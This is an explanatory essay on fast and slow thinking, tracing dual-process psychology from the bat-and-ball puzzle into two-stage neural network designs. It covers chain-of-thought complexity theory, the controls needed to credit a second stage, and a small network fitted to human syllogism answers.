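# Intuition and deliberation as separate stages in neural reasoning systems, and how benchmarks test them

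## Fast and slow thinking, from psychology to network design

Some neural networks answer a problem in two stages, making a quick first attempt and then running a slower computation that may change it. Their designers often borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers distinguish fast, low-effort intuition from slow, effortful deliberation. The standard example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball.

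A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, and together they cost 2x + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, which comes from an easier calculation, $1.10 minus $1.00, that counts the ball's price once instead of twice. A 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

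The puzzle is the first of three items in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third of them solved none of the items and 17 percent solved all three. Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer usually comes first, even to people who end up right. Some had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents beside it, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of other people would solve the puzzle, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap.

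A network's first pass produces a quick answer, like the crossed-out 10 cents. A second stage then does further computation meant to improve on that answer, like the correction. Psychologists have argued for fifty years about the human side of this analogy.

### From Wason and Evans to Kahneman

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised reasoning puzzles that most people fail, including one in which they must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016), Jonathan Evans, who worked with Wason, credits those puzzles with leading to the first dual-process theory of reasoning, which the two published in 1975. In the early theories, deliberation mostly supplied reasons for an answer that intuition had already settled. In later theories, deliberation worked out a better answer to replace the first. Evans drew this contrast in a Social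 Science Space interview, *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1, for fast and automatic thinking, and System 2, for slow and effortful thinking, in 1999. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. By then Stanovich and Evans had both stopped using them, because the labels suggest two specific places in the brain. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) refer instead to Type 1 and Type 2 processes and define them by only a few features. Type 1 processing runs by itself and needs no working memory, the limited store for information in use. Type 2 processing depends heavily on working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person sets aside what is true to suppose something else.

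On their account, the other features usually listed (fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, biased or correct) typically accompany one type or the other but don't define it. They consider it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from speed, and another to blame intuition for every error and credit deliberation with every success. Similarly, the slowness of a network's second stage is no evidence that it deliberates, because that stage takes longer than the first pass by construction.

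Theorists also disagree about how the two types fit together. In a default-interventionist theory, which Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman favour, intuition produces a default answer and deliberation may then intervene. In Steven Sloman's parallel theory, both run from the start and any conflict between them is resolved at the end. Engineers have built systems that follow each of these designs.

### Answering twice

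Crossed-out answers show that some people correct themselves, but a finished answer usually doesn't show what came before it. In 2011 Thompson, Turner and Pennycook introduced the two-response method, in which a person answers each problem twice, first as quickly as possible and then with unlimited time. Researchers make it hard to deliberate over the first answer. In *Adieu Bias*, an experiment with French speakers, participants had to memorise four dots in a three-by-three grid before each problem. For one type of problem they then had three seconds to respond, and after that they had to pick the dot pattern out of four candidates. The problem then appeared again for a second answer, with no deadline.

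In seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, reported in *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) found that people who finished with the right answer had more often started with it than with a wrong one. If sound reasoning were a matter of correction, most of them would have started with a wrong answer.

That finding is easy to overstate, because few people solve this puzzle at all. Suppose that 15 people in 100 eventually get the right answer, and that 10 of them get it immediately. Most of the correct answers are then intuitive, even though 90 of the 100 people's first answers are wrong.

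Training changes how many people solve the bat-and-ball puzzle. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, began with a rough trial on 104 people, after excluding 19 who already knew the puzzle and its answer. Before any explanation, 21 percent solved it. After reading a few sentences on why 10 cents fails and 5 cents works, 68 percent solved a version about fruit. They then had 6.5 seconds to read and answer a third version, and 54 percent of those who met the deadline got it right. The trial had no untrained group, and the third version offered four answers, so guessing would have scored 25 percent.

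Boissin and colleagues fixed this in two further studies of 99 people each, which assigned participants at random to receive the explanation or not and used the two-response method before and after. Most of the trained participants now gave the right answer on their first response. The effect was still there two months later, when the researchers retested people from the second of these studies. So a skill that at first needs deliberation can quickly become intuitive. Similarly, if training improves a network's first pass enough, its second stage can have little left to do. The gap between the two stages therefore depends on the training as much as on the design.

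### What De Neys objects to

Wim De Neys, a psychologist who co-authored several of these experiments, has drawn two general criticisms from them. His first, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023), is of what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce a certain kind of answer, such as the logically correct one when intuition favors another.

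Besides the two-response results, De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, who restricted people's chance to deliberate on a wide range of reasoning problems. Accuracy fell from 62 to 52 percent. If deliberation were the only source of correct answers, accuracy should have fallen much further. Even people who answer wrongly seem to sense that something is wrong. In one task, people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from either a tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a tray with 9 in 100. Many choose the large tray because it holds more red marbles, although the small one gives the better chance. But they take longer and are less confident than when the large tray holds 11 red marbles and so has both more red marbles and the better odds. Researchers have also found this sensitivity under time pressure and memory load, which suggests that the ratio has some influence on quick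 thinking.

A defender of exclusivity can reply that hurried people still deliberate a little. De Neys admits that no experiment can exclude this, since the theory does not specify how many seconds of thought, or how much mental load, separates intuition from deliberation. But tighter deadlines and heavier loads have typically left the results unchanged. Evans argues instead, in the interview with Social Science Space, that the problems in these studies were so simple that their surface structure could trigger the right answer without any reasoning. Stanovich is not surprised that intuitive answers can be correct, because a rule that a person has practised enough becomes automatic. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, an essay on a discussion forum, gives an example. Its author had practised ratios and exponential growth enough that the right answers to the other two items on Frederick's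 test came to mind unprompted, but the bat and ball problem still brought the wrong one to mind.

Frederick's later work casts doubt on how reliably deliberation corrects intuition. Meyer and Frederick (2023) report 59 studies, with 72,310 participants, of how people form and revise intuitions. Most of the studies used the bat-and-ball problem. They tried many ways of making people reflect, but the wrong answer often survived, and many participants kept it even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions "can be very sticky". Meyer and Frederick also doubt that intuition produces as many of the right answers as De Neys believes, so the dispute over exclusivity remains unresolved. De Neys accepts that deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong answer, but the two camps disagree about how often.

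The second criticism is about logic and needs no experiment. Deliberation takes time and effort, so something must decide when to start it. In the traditional account, System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when its own answer conflicts with the intuitive one. But System 2 has no answer to compare until it has deliberated, so it would have to be running already to decide whether to run. De Neys considers the possible repairs and finds that each fails. A quick preliminary check does not help, because if it can work out the rival answer, full deliberation is unnecessary, and if it cannot, it has nothing to compare. A separate monitor, a "System 3", would also need System 2's answer. Running both systems all the time removes the decision, but every easy question then requires full deliberation, and nobody can trust the quick answer until the slow one arrives. Supposing that people never switch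 by themselves is at least consistent, but it does not explain the people who do correct themselves.

De Neys's own solution gives up exclusivity. Intuition may produce both answers, each with some strength between 0 and 1, and the closeness of the two strengths decides whether deliberation begins. As a possible formula De Neys offers

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions and U is the resulting uncertainty. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold. Take a threshold of 0.7, purely for illustration. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, U is 0.9 and the person deliberates. If deliberation then suppresses the second intuition from 0.6 to 0.2, U drops to 0.5 and deliberation stops. When a problem prompts no intuition at all, both strengths are zero, U is 1, and the person has to work the answer out.

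The scheme avoids the circularity because it needs only quantities that intuition already supplies. Its weakness is that the formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct. If "10 cents" has strength 0.9 in someone's mind and "5 cents" has 0.3, U is 0.4 and the person immediately gives the wrong answer. De Neys presents this as a consequence of the model, and it does explain why people make the mistake, but a machine built this way would leave its most confident errors uncorrected. The formula is also only a sketch, although other researchers have since fitted process models to two-response data.

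Some psychologists would drop the distinction between intuition and deliberation. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep it and treat reasoning as ordinary decision making from several cues. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, instructed 128 people to decide intuitively or deliberately. The instructions changed how long people took and how conscious their decisions felt, but a single process model could account for both kinds of decision. If people do use a single process, a network might reproduce the difference between fast and slow thinking by running one mechanism for longer, without needing a second.

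### How engineers took up the distinction

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Booch, Fabiano and colleagues proposed an early research programme for applying Kahneman's theory to machines. The paper contains ten groups of research questions and no experiments. They drew "a very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, which learns patterns from data, and between System 2 and symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules and searches for a solution. The parallel was loose partly because human intuition includes common sense and some grasp of cause and effect, which they thought machine learning lacked.

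Booch and colleagues wanted many small components, with a governing component that selects which ones act. They suggested handing a problem to the slow side when the fast side finds no solution, when a mistake would do serious harm, or when somebody will need an explanation. These triggers avoid De Neys's circle, since a program can check each of them without first computing the slow answer. The first trigger misses the bat-and-ball case, though, because the fast side finds a wrong solution. Booch and colleagues also describe how people's slow solutions accumulate as examples that fast thinking can later use, much as Boissin's participants learned to answer at once, and they ask when a machine should likewise move problems from the slow side to the fast side.

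Many later systems use neural networks for both stages. A neural network turns an input, such as the given digits of a Sudoku puzzle, into an output through layers of simple calculations, with each layer working on the numbers produced by the one before it. The network's parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. In training, a program compares the network's outputs on many examples with the desired ones and adjusts the parameters a little each time to reduce the error. The number of parameters is a rough measure of the network's capacity, which is the range of functions it can represent.

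Engineers have built a fast and a slow stage into such systems in five main ways:

- With parallel pathways, a fast and a slow branch process the same input side by side, and the network combines their results.
- With two-speed recurrence, the network applies the same weights repeatedly to an internal state, one part of which changes at every step and another part only every few steps.
- With draft then revision, the system produces a complete answer and then takes that answer as input to produce a better one.
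- With separate modules and a controller, a fast solver and a slow solver are distinct components, and the controller chooses between them, as Booch and colleagues proposed.
- With one model and optional reasoning, a single language model (a network that generates text) either answers directly or first writes out intermediate steps.

To find out whether any of these works, researchers begin with a held-out test, which uses only problems kept out of training. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a high score on those is weak evidence. Researchers may then carry out an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component and measure how far the score falls. If the score falls by 20 points when they remove the second stage, the loss of deliberation may not account for the whole drop. They may also have removed a large share of the parameters and most of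 the computing time, and perhaps a part of the training that had been improving the first pass.

The two-response method has a milder form of the same trouble, since people give the second answer with more time, a second look at the problem and no dots to remember. Psychologists can accept this because they mainly want to know what people can do without deliberating. Engineers who credit a gain to the second stage need to know whether it came from deliberation or from that stage being bigger, running for longer or having had better training.

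## What a second stage can add in theory, and what must be held equal to show it

Running a network for longer is different from making it bigger, because some calculations have to happen in a certain order. For example, a list of instructions might swap neighbouring cups in a row of five, labelled A to E. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BACDE and then into BCADE. The same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement. The obvious method is to update the arrangement after every swap, which takes k successive updates for a list of k swaps.

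A team can finish sooner. One person combines the first and second swaps into a single rearrangement while another combines the third and fourth, and so on. The team then combines the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. Extra people let more of the work happen at once, but a longer list still takes more rounds. In a neural network, extra parameters are like extra people, and successive layers are like rounds.

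### Transformers with a fixed number of layers

The formal results concern the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates all these lists at once, and a mechanism called attention lets each token's update depend on other tokens. A longer input increases the computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

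Complexity theorists compare such a network to a circuit of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth (the longest route from input to output) and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length n, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each gate can read any number of inputs.

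Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier result, partly their own, that a transformer which answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. The result holds for any weights, however they were trained. It assumes that the network's numerical precision, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to represent a position in the input.

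It is not known whether the cup problem lies outside TC0. A machine with 120 internal states, one for each arrangement, can solve the problem by reading the list once. Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of n can simulate any such finite-state machine, and theorists call the class of problems those circuits solve NC1. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but no one has proved it. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists the question as open, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) still treats the answer as a conjecture. If TC0 is smaller, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length. For four cups, a constant-depth circuit does exist.

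### What extra steps add

A transformer gets more rounds if it writes tokens and reads them back, because each new token takes another pass through all the layers, with everything written so far as input. The text a language model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass has only one easy update to make.

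Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a trace adds, depending on its length:

- With a number of tokens proportional to log n, the transformer can solve at most the problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory. They found no concrete problem for which so short a trace would help.
- With a number proportional to n, it can do the work of any finite-state machine, including the one for the cups.
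- With a number polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

To show that longer traces add power, they constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps and using attention to look up what it wrote earlier. The construction assumes that attention weights the selected tokens equally and ignores the rest, that a token cannot attend to itself, and that one normalisation step is slightly more general than usual. The upper limits in the list hold without these idealisations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that, for networks that use a constant number of bits per number, T written tokens are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

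A network can also gain rounds without writing anything, by reusing the same layers. This recurrence raises its effective depth, the number of layers applied in sequence, counting a reused layer each time it runs. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a number of repeats proportional to log n is enough for finite-state machines and for determining whether a path connects two points in a graph. In the graph construction described in *Looped Transformers*, a two-layer block runs repeatedly, and each run doubles the length of the paths it can detect, so a graph of 100 points needs seven runs. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is a million for 100 points, so a small number of serial steps can still require a very large number of operations.

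### What training finds

Theorems about what a transformer can represent show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem in which each token is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Networks trained to write the running result after every token answered correctly at every length up to 128 tokens. When the researchers replaced these running results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

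He and colleagues also trained networks without a trace, and gave them the correct running result at every position during training so that they would not fail for lack of feedback. Networks with two layers followed the sequence correctly for about 8 tokens, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. This agrees with the theory that a fixed depth is enough for short inputs but not longer ones.

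Other results from the same experiments look more like failures of training. For one group of rearrangements, a constant-depth circuit can compute the answer at any length, yet networks without a trace reached only 25 percent accuracy at length 128. Networks also stayed at chance when their trace recorded only every k-th result, so that each step had to combine k tokens. Four layers could follow about 30 tokens without a trace, so they should have been more than deep enough to combine two or three at a time.

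### Training the second stage into the first pass

However, a second stage may do work that a better-trained first pass could have done, much as trained participants came to solve the bat-and-ball problem on their first response.

He and colleagues gave several of these tasks in words to Qwen3 language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One task is equivalent to adding minutes on a clock, so order does not matter and a running total is enough. Without a written trace, no model got more than 3 percent right, even with only four steps. The small transformers had learned to do clock addition over 128 steps without a trace, although the language models had a harder version because they had to look up every step in a table in the prompt. Someone who tested only the language models could easily have concluded that the task requires written steps.

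Engineers can use distillation to train a first pass on a second stage's answers. One network learns to reproduce the answers of another, which may have used a long trace to find them. Suppose a system's first pass solves 40 percent of problems and its second stage raises this to 70. If distillation then brings the first pass to 66 percent, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 4, even though the second stage still reaches 70 percent. The original gap showed that the second stage was useful to that first pass, but not that the problems required deliberation.

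A first pass alone might solve every problem in a benchmark, although it might need many more parameters or training examples to do so. The results on TC0 are about inputs that grow without limit, whereas a standard Sudoku always has 81 cells. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* also implies that d layers can handle finite-state and graph problems up to a length that grows exponentially with d.

A first pass can learn only so much. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on it. They prove that no training can raise a transformer's accuracy above this ceiling if the number of passes stays constant as inputs grow. For the five-object task, the ceiling is chance, assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Distillation cannot overcome this limit, because the distilled network still answers in a single pass.

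For most benchmarks, nobody knows the highest score a model could reach by answering immediately. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the reasoning trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved between 13 and 33 percent of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. He et al. interpret these remaining scores as what the models can solve without serial computation. But these models had learned to answer after a trace, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if trained to answer immediately.

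### An argument that two processes are necessary

In a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) makes the stronger claim that any intelligent agent needs both System 1, which the thesis identifies with neural networks, and System 2, identified with symbolic programs. Riedmiller defines intelligence as getting the best accuracy with given resources. An agent must be able to solve any solvable problem when time and memory are unlimited, find the best available answer when they are limited, and learn as much as possible from limited data. Riedmiller argues that neither kind of system meets all three requirements alone. The argument combines published theorems with examples of successful hybrid systems. It contains no new proof that both systems are necessary, and Riedmiller concludes that the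 analysis gives "strong indications" that they are.

The requirement about unlimited resources gives the least support to a separate symbolic module. A single pass through a network does not meet it, but Riedmiller accepts that a language model with a trace does in theory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that a transformer with an unlimited trace can imitate any Turing machine. Riedmiller doubts that this carries over to practice, and cites experiments in which models wrote faulty traces but gave correct answers, or failed on long puzzles. Those experiments tested particular models and do not show that a better-trained network would fail in the same way.

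To illustrate the problem of limited time, Riedmiller imagines someone who wants to collect every kind of candy bar in the country from as few shops as possible. With 100 items, an exact search takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. A greedy method, which always goes to the shop with the most bars still missing, takes 10,000 steps and gives a reasonable approximation. This is a good reason to want shortcuts, but the greedy method is itself an explicit program. Riedmiller replies that finding such shortcuts is also hard, and that trained intuition can supply them. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a neural network suggests promising moves and a search explores them. AlphaGo shows that this combination works very well, but it doesn't show that no other method would.

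This part of the thesis also assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that many hard problems have no exact algorithm faster than exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, notes that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true, and that the new algorithm does not solve problems such as the travelling salesman any faster. Riedmiller's practical point still holds, because it requires only that exact answers often take too long.

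According to the argument about limited data, an agent needs prior assumptions to narrow down the rules that could explain its examples. Riedmiller's main illustration is DreamCoder, in which a neural network proposes rules and a symbolic component checks and consolidates them. DreamCoder too shows that a hybrid can work, but researchers need a controlled comparison to show that it works better than one network with the same resources.

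### Other explanations for a gain, and their controls

When a two-stage system beats a one-stage system, at least eight other differences between them could be responsible.

| What may differ | How it can raise the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | More weights give the network more capacity | A one-stage network with the same number of weights |
| Total operations | The system does more calculation per answer | A one-stage network that spends the same operations another way |
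| Effective depth | More layers run in sequence, whichever module they belong to | One module run to the same depth |
| Samples or votes | The system has more chances to be right | The same number of attempts for the first pass, combined in the same way |
| Training signal | Extra feedback, such as scoring the answer after every round, also improves the first pass | The same feedback for the one-stage network, or a first pass distilled from the full system |
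| Augmentation | Rotated or recoloured copies add training examples, or extra votes at test time | The same copies for both systems, in training and in testing |
| Extra input information | The second stage receives hints, labels or tool results | The same information for both systems |
| Tuning effort | Designers adjust their own system more carefully than its rival | Equal tuning budgets and several random seeds for both |

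When layers share weights, two networks can easily have the same number of parameters but use very different numbers of operations. Suppose each layer has a million weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token. If we ignore the computation for attention, five ways of building a network compare as follows.

| Network | Weights | Effective depth | Operations per input token |
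|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 4 million | 4 | 8 million |
| The same 4 layers, run 16 times | 4 million | 64 | 128 million |
| 64 separate layers, run once | 64 million | 64 | 128 million |
| 4 layers, each four times as wide, run once | 64 million | 4 | 128 million |
| The original 4 layers, run once, with 15 blank tokens added per input token | 4 million | 4 | 128 million |

Running the four layers 16 times leaves the number of weights unchanged but takes 16 times as many operations. A paper that compares this network only with the four layers run once can report equal weights, but it can't show whether the gain came from serial steps or from more calculation. The wide network uses the same number of operations at a depth of 4. If the repeated layers outperform it, neither the number of weights nor the number of operations can explain the result. If they do worse, the result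 is harder to interpret, because the wide network also has 16 times as many weights. The network with blank tokens avoids this problem by matching both weights and operations. Blank tokens allow more parallel computation without adding depth, although the network must be trained to use them.

Repeating a computation may not be enough if the network has nowhere to store intermediate results. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a single block of 3.2 million parameters, which runs up to 18 times, on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Without extra memory tokens for storing these results, the network solved 2.5 percent of the test puzzles, and with eight of them it solved 57.4 percent. In another series of runs, increasing the memory from 8 tokens to 64 reduced the average number of steps from 11.6 to 8.25. But the total work, counted over every token at every step, rose by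 16 percent, so a network that takes fewer steps does not necessarily do less calculation.

Tuning had an equally large effect. Sapunov's network uses adaptive halting, a learned signal that determines when it stops. One number sets how readily the network stops at the start of training. At the usual value of zero, it first stopped after two steps and soon settled at about five to seven, and most runs continued to stop early throughout training. One configuration solved 4.1 percent of the puzzles at that setting and 57.9 percent after Sapunov changed the number to −3. A researcher who tuned this number for a new system but left it at the default in the comparison system could have reported a gain of more than 50 points that had nothing to do with the design. Results also depended on the training data. The block reached about 57 percent after training on 3.83 million puzzles, but only 8 percent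 after training on 1,000 puzzles and their augmented copies.

Extra attempts can also be mistaken for deliberation. Some benchmarks report pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k submitted answers is right. If a first pass is right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, two attempts give a pass@2 of 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. Real errors tend to coincide, so the gain is usually smaller, and none of it comes from improving an answer. Still, many short attempts cannot always replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that it can take exponentially many short traces to match one long trace, and supports this with the conjecture that constant-depth circuits cannot decide whether two points in a graph are connected.

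### Three claims that need different tests

Researchers who report that deliberation helps may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the system does better with the second stage than without it. Comparing the answers before and after the second stage tests this for one trained system. A test of whether the design needs a second stage at all should compare the full system with a first pass trained separately on the same data, with as much feedback and tuning. Distilling the full system into that first pass makes the test stricter.

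A more specific claim is that serial computation helps. To test it, researchers keep the weights, operations and training the same and change only whether the operations happen in sequence. For example, they can compare repeating layers with adding blank tokens, or one long trace with several short ones of the same total length. A second stage that only collects votes can pass the first test, but there is no reason to expect it to pass this one.

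The strongest claim is that a separate deliberative module helps. To test it, the two modules should be compared with a single module that runs to the same effective depth and matches their combined number of weights, operations and training. The theory gives no particular reason to expect two modules to do better than one. Merrill and Sabharwal's results require only one transformer that reads its own output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that one network with repeated layers can perform any deterministic computation that a trace can, in the same number of iterations.

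Suppose a separately trained first pass solves 40 percent of a benchmark and a two-module system solves 70 percent. A control with blank tokens, matched in weights and operations, solves 45 percent, and a single module run to the same depth solves 69 percent. The second stage then adds 30 points, at least 24 of which depend on doing the work in sequence. Having a separate module accounts for only one point, which could easily be due to the random seed.

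## Small networks fitted to human answers on syllogisms

A network with only a few hundred weights is well suited to such controls, because its designer can count every weight and train another network of the same size with very little compute. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, built a network with one path for intuition and another for deliberation, and trained both to predict how people answer syllogisms. The deliberation path predicted better, but it also has almost three times as many parameters as the intuition path, so either the extra capacity or the deliberative design could explain the result.

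### Sixty-four pairs of premises

A syllogism combines two premises into a conclusion. For example, "Some artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists" lead to "Some artists are chemists". The premises share a middle term (the bakers), and the conclusion relates the other two terms. Each premise has one of four forms: all are, some are, none are, or some are not. Each premise can also mention its terms in either order, which makes four arrangements. There are therefore 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible pairs of premises.

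If A and C are the two outer terms and B is the middle one, a person can give nine possible answers. Eight are conclusions about A and C, which can take any of the four forms in either order, from "All A are C" to "Some C are not A". The ninth is that nothing follows. If some As, Bs and Cs exist, 27 of the 64 premise pairs have at least one valid conclusion and 37 have none.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Theories of the Syllogism*, pooled six sets of results from the United States and Italy, with 20 to 56 participants each, in which people drew their own conclusions from all 64 pairs. The result is a table of 64 rows and nine columns that shows what percentage of people gave each answer. Take this pair:

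- Some architects are bankers.
- Some bankers are chefs.

Sixty-one percent of participants concluded that some architects are chefs, and 33 percent correctly answered that nothing follows. The conclusion is invalid because the bankers who are architects and the bankers who are chefs may be different people. A network trained on the table should therefore give the invalid conclusion a probability of 0.61 and the correct answer 0.33. It would score worse if it gave the correct answer a probability of 1.

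For some pairs of premises, almost all the human answers that the networks are fitted to are wrong. "All bakers are artists" and "No chemist is a baker" together imply only that some artists are not chemists, and 1 percent of people drew that conclusion. Most concluded that no chemist is an artist, or that no artist is a chemist. A network that matched people perfectly would therefore get this pair right only 1 percent of the time. A higher score on this benchmark means that a network answers more like people do, including their mistakes, and it may not reason any better.

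The score is the correlation between the 576 predicted percentages and the observed ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that always predicted the average percentages, whatever the premises, would score about 0.45 rather than zero, because people answer "nothing follows" about 30 percent of the time and hardly ever give some of the other answers.

### Mental models and counterexamples

Anthony's design draws on mental-model theory, which Philip Johnson-Laird first proposed for syllogisms in 1975. According to the theory, people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises and draw a conclusion from them. A careful reasoner then looks for a counterexample, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In *Reasoning About Properties* (2021), Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe mReasoner, a program with an intuitive system that draws the initial conclusion and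 a deliberative system that looks for counterexamples.

Given the architects, bankers and chefs, the intuitive system represents a small group that includes someone who is all three. It then uses two rules of thumb to word a conclusion. If a premise contains "some", the conclusion does too, and if a premise is negative, so is the conclusion. The terms appear in the order in which they were added to the group. The program produces "some architects are chefs", the conclusion most people draw.

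The deliberative system tries to refute this conclusion. It can add a person to the group, move a property from one person to another, or split one person into two. Here it splits the person with all three occupations into an architect who is a banker and a banker who is a chef. Both premises are still true, but no architect is a chef any more. The program then looks for a weaker conclusion that this counterexample doesn't refute, finds none, and answers that nothing follows.

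Four numbers control the program: how many individuals it represents, how often it includes untypical ones, how likely it is to search for a counterexample, and how likely it is to try a weaker conclusion after finding one. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird ran it with 1,512 combinations of these numbers and kept the one that best fitted the table of human answers, with a correlation of 0.80. This correlation is slightly inflated because they chose the combination on the same data they scored it on, although four adjustable numbers leave little room for overfitting 576 percentages.

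In the best-fitting combination, the program searched for a counterexample 60 percent of the time. Since some of the 1,512 combinations included no search, this second stage must have improved the fit. But the program also relies on the search to conclude that "nothing follows", so without it the program would miss one of the most common human answers. The pattern of errors gives the theory some independent support. People drew a correct conclusion 67 percent of the time when the program's rules of thumb lead to one, and 17 percent when they don't.

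### Two paths that never meet

Both paths in Anthony's network receive the same 29 numbers, which describe the two premises. The intuition path uses them to calculate four intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and from those it calculates the probability of each of the nine answers.

The deliberation path has four hidden units of its own, which feed a gate and five "candidate states" of four units each. For each syllogism, the gate assigns the five states weights that add up to 1, and the path averages the states using those weights to produce its nine probabilities. Anthony compares both paths with a one-pass baseline, an ordinary network with 64 hidden units.

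A layer with m inputs and n outputs has m × n weights plus n offsets. The published totals then break down as follows.

| Network | Part | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition path | 29 inputs to 4 units | 120 |
| | 4 units to 9 answers | 45 |
| | Total | 165 |
| Deliberation path | 29 inputs to 4 units | 120 |
| | 4 units to five states of 4 units each | 100 |
| | 4 units to the gate's 5 weights | 25 |
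| | Output | 225 |
| | Total | 470 |
| One-pass baseline | 29 inputs to 64 units | 1,920 |
| | 64 units to 9 answers | 585 |
| | Total | 2,505 |

The 225 output parameters could equally come from a separate output layer for each of the five states or from one layer that reads all five states together with the path's first four units.

Anthony's deliberation path starts again from the premises and receives neither the intuition path's answer nor its hidden units, so it has no first answer to correct. In mReasoner, by contrast, the second system starts from the first system's conclusion and tries to refute it. Anthony acknowledges that the deliberation path doesn't build alternative models, search for counterexamples or revise a conclusion, and uses "deliberation" as an analogy for a more structured computation that improves on a weak one.

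Anthony trained the two paths together by adding up their errors with equal weight, but this hardly connects them. The whole network has 635 parameters, which is exactly 165 plus 470, so the paths have no weights in common. Adjusting the weights of one path does nothing to the other. They are in effect two separately trained models, and deleting the intuition path would leave the deliberation path's predictions unchanged. (For the same reason, the equal weighting, which Anthony lists among the untested choices, should make almost no difference.)

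Both paths also learn from the same human answers. The training data does not separate people's quick answers from their considered ones, so only its small size and simple design make the intuition path intuitive.

### Results on unseen syllogisms

In early trials, Anthony found that networks trained on the whole table of human answers could fit it almost perfectly, so the reported results come from held-out tests. Anthony divided the 64 syllogisms into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four. Over all 64 syllogisms, the correlation with human answers was 0.815 for the deliberation path, 0.727 for the intuition path and 0.711 for the baseline. The results varied considerably across the five groups.

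| Test group | One-pass baseline | Intuition path | Deliberation path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.852 | 0.660 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.828 | 0.863 |
| 4 | 0.735 | 0.739 | 0.826 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.752 | 0.904 |
| Mean | 0.714 | 0.721 | 0.814 |

The deliberation path beat the intuition path in every group (paired test, p = 0.010). Its average lead over the baseline was slightly larger (0.100, compared with 0.093 over the intuition path), but that lead was not significant (p = 0.192) because it varied so much between groups. The deliberation path was ahead of the baseline by 0.277 in the third group and behind it by 0.121 in the first.

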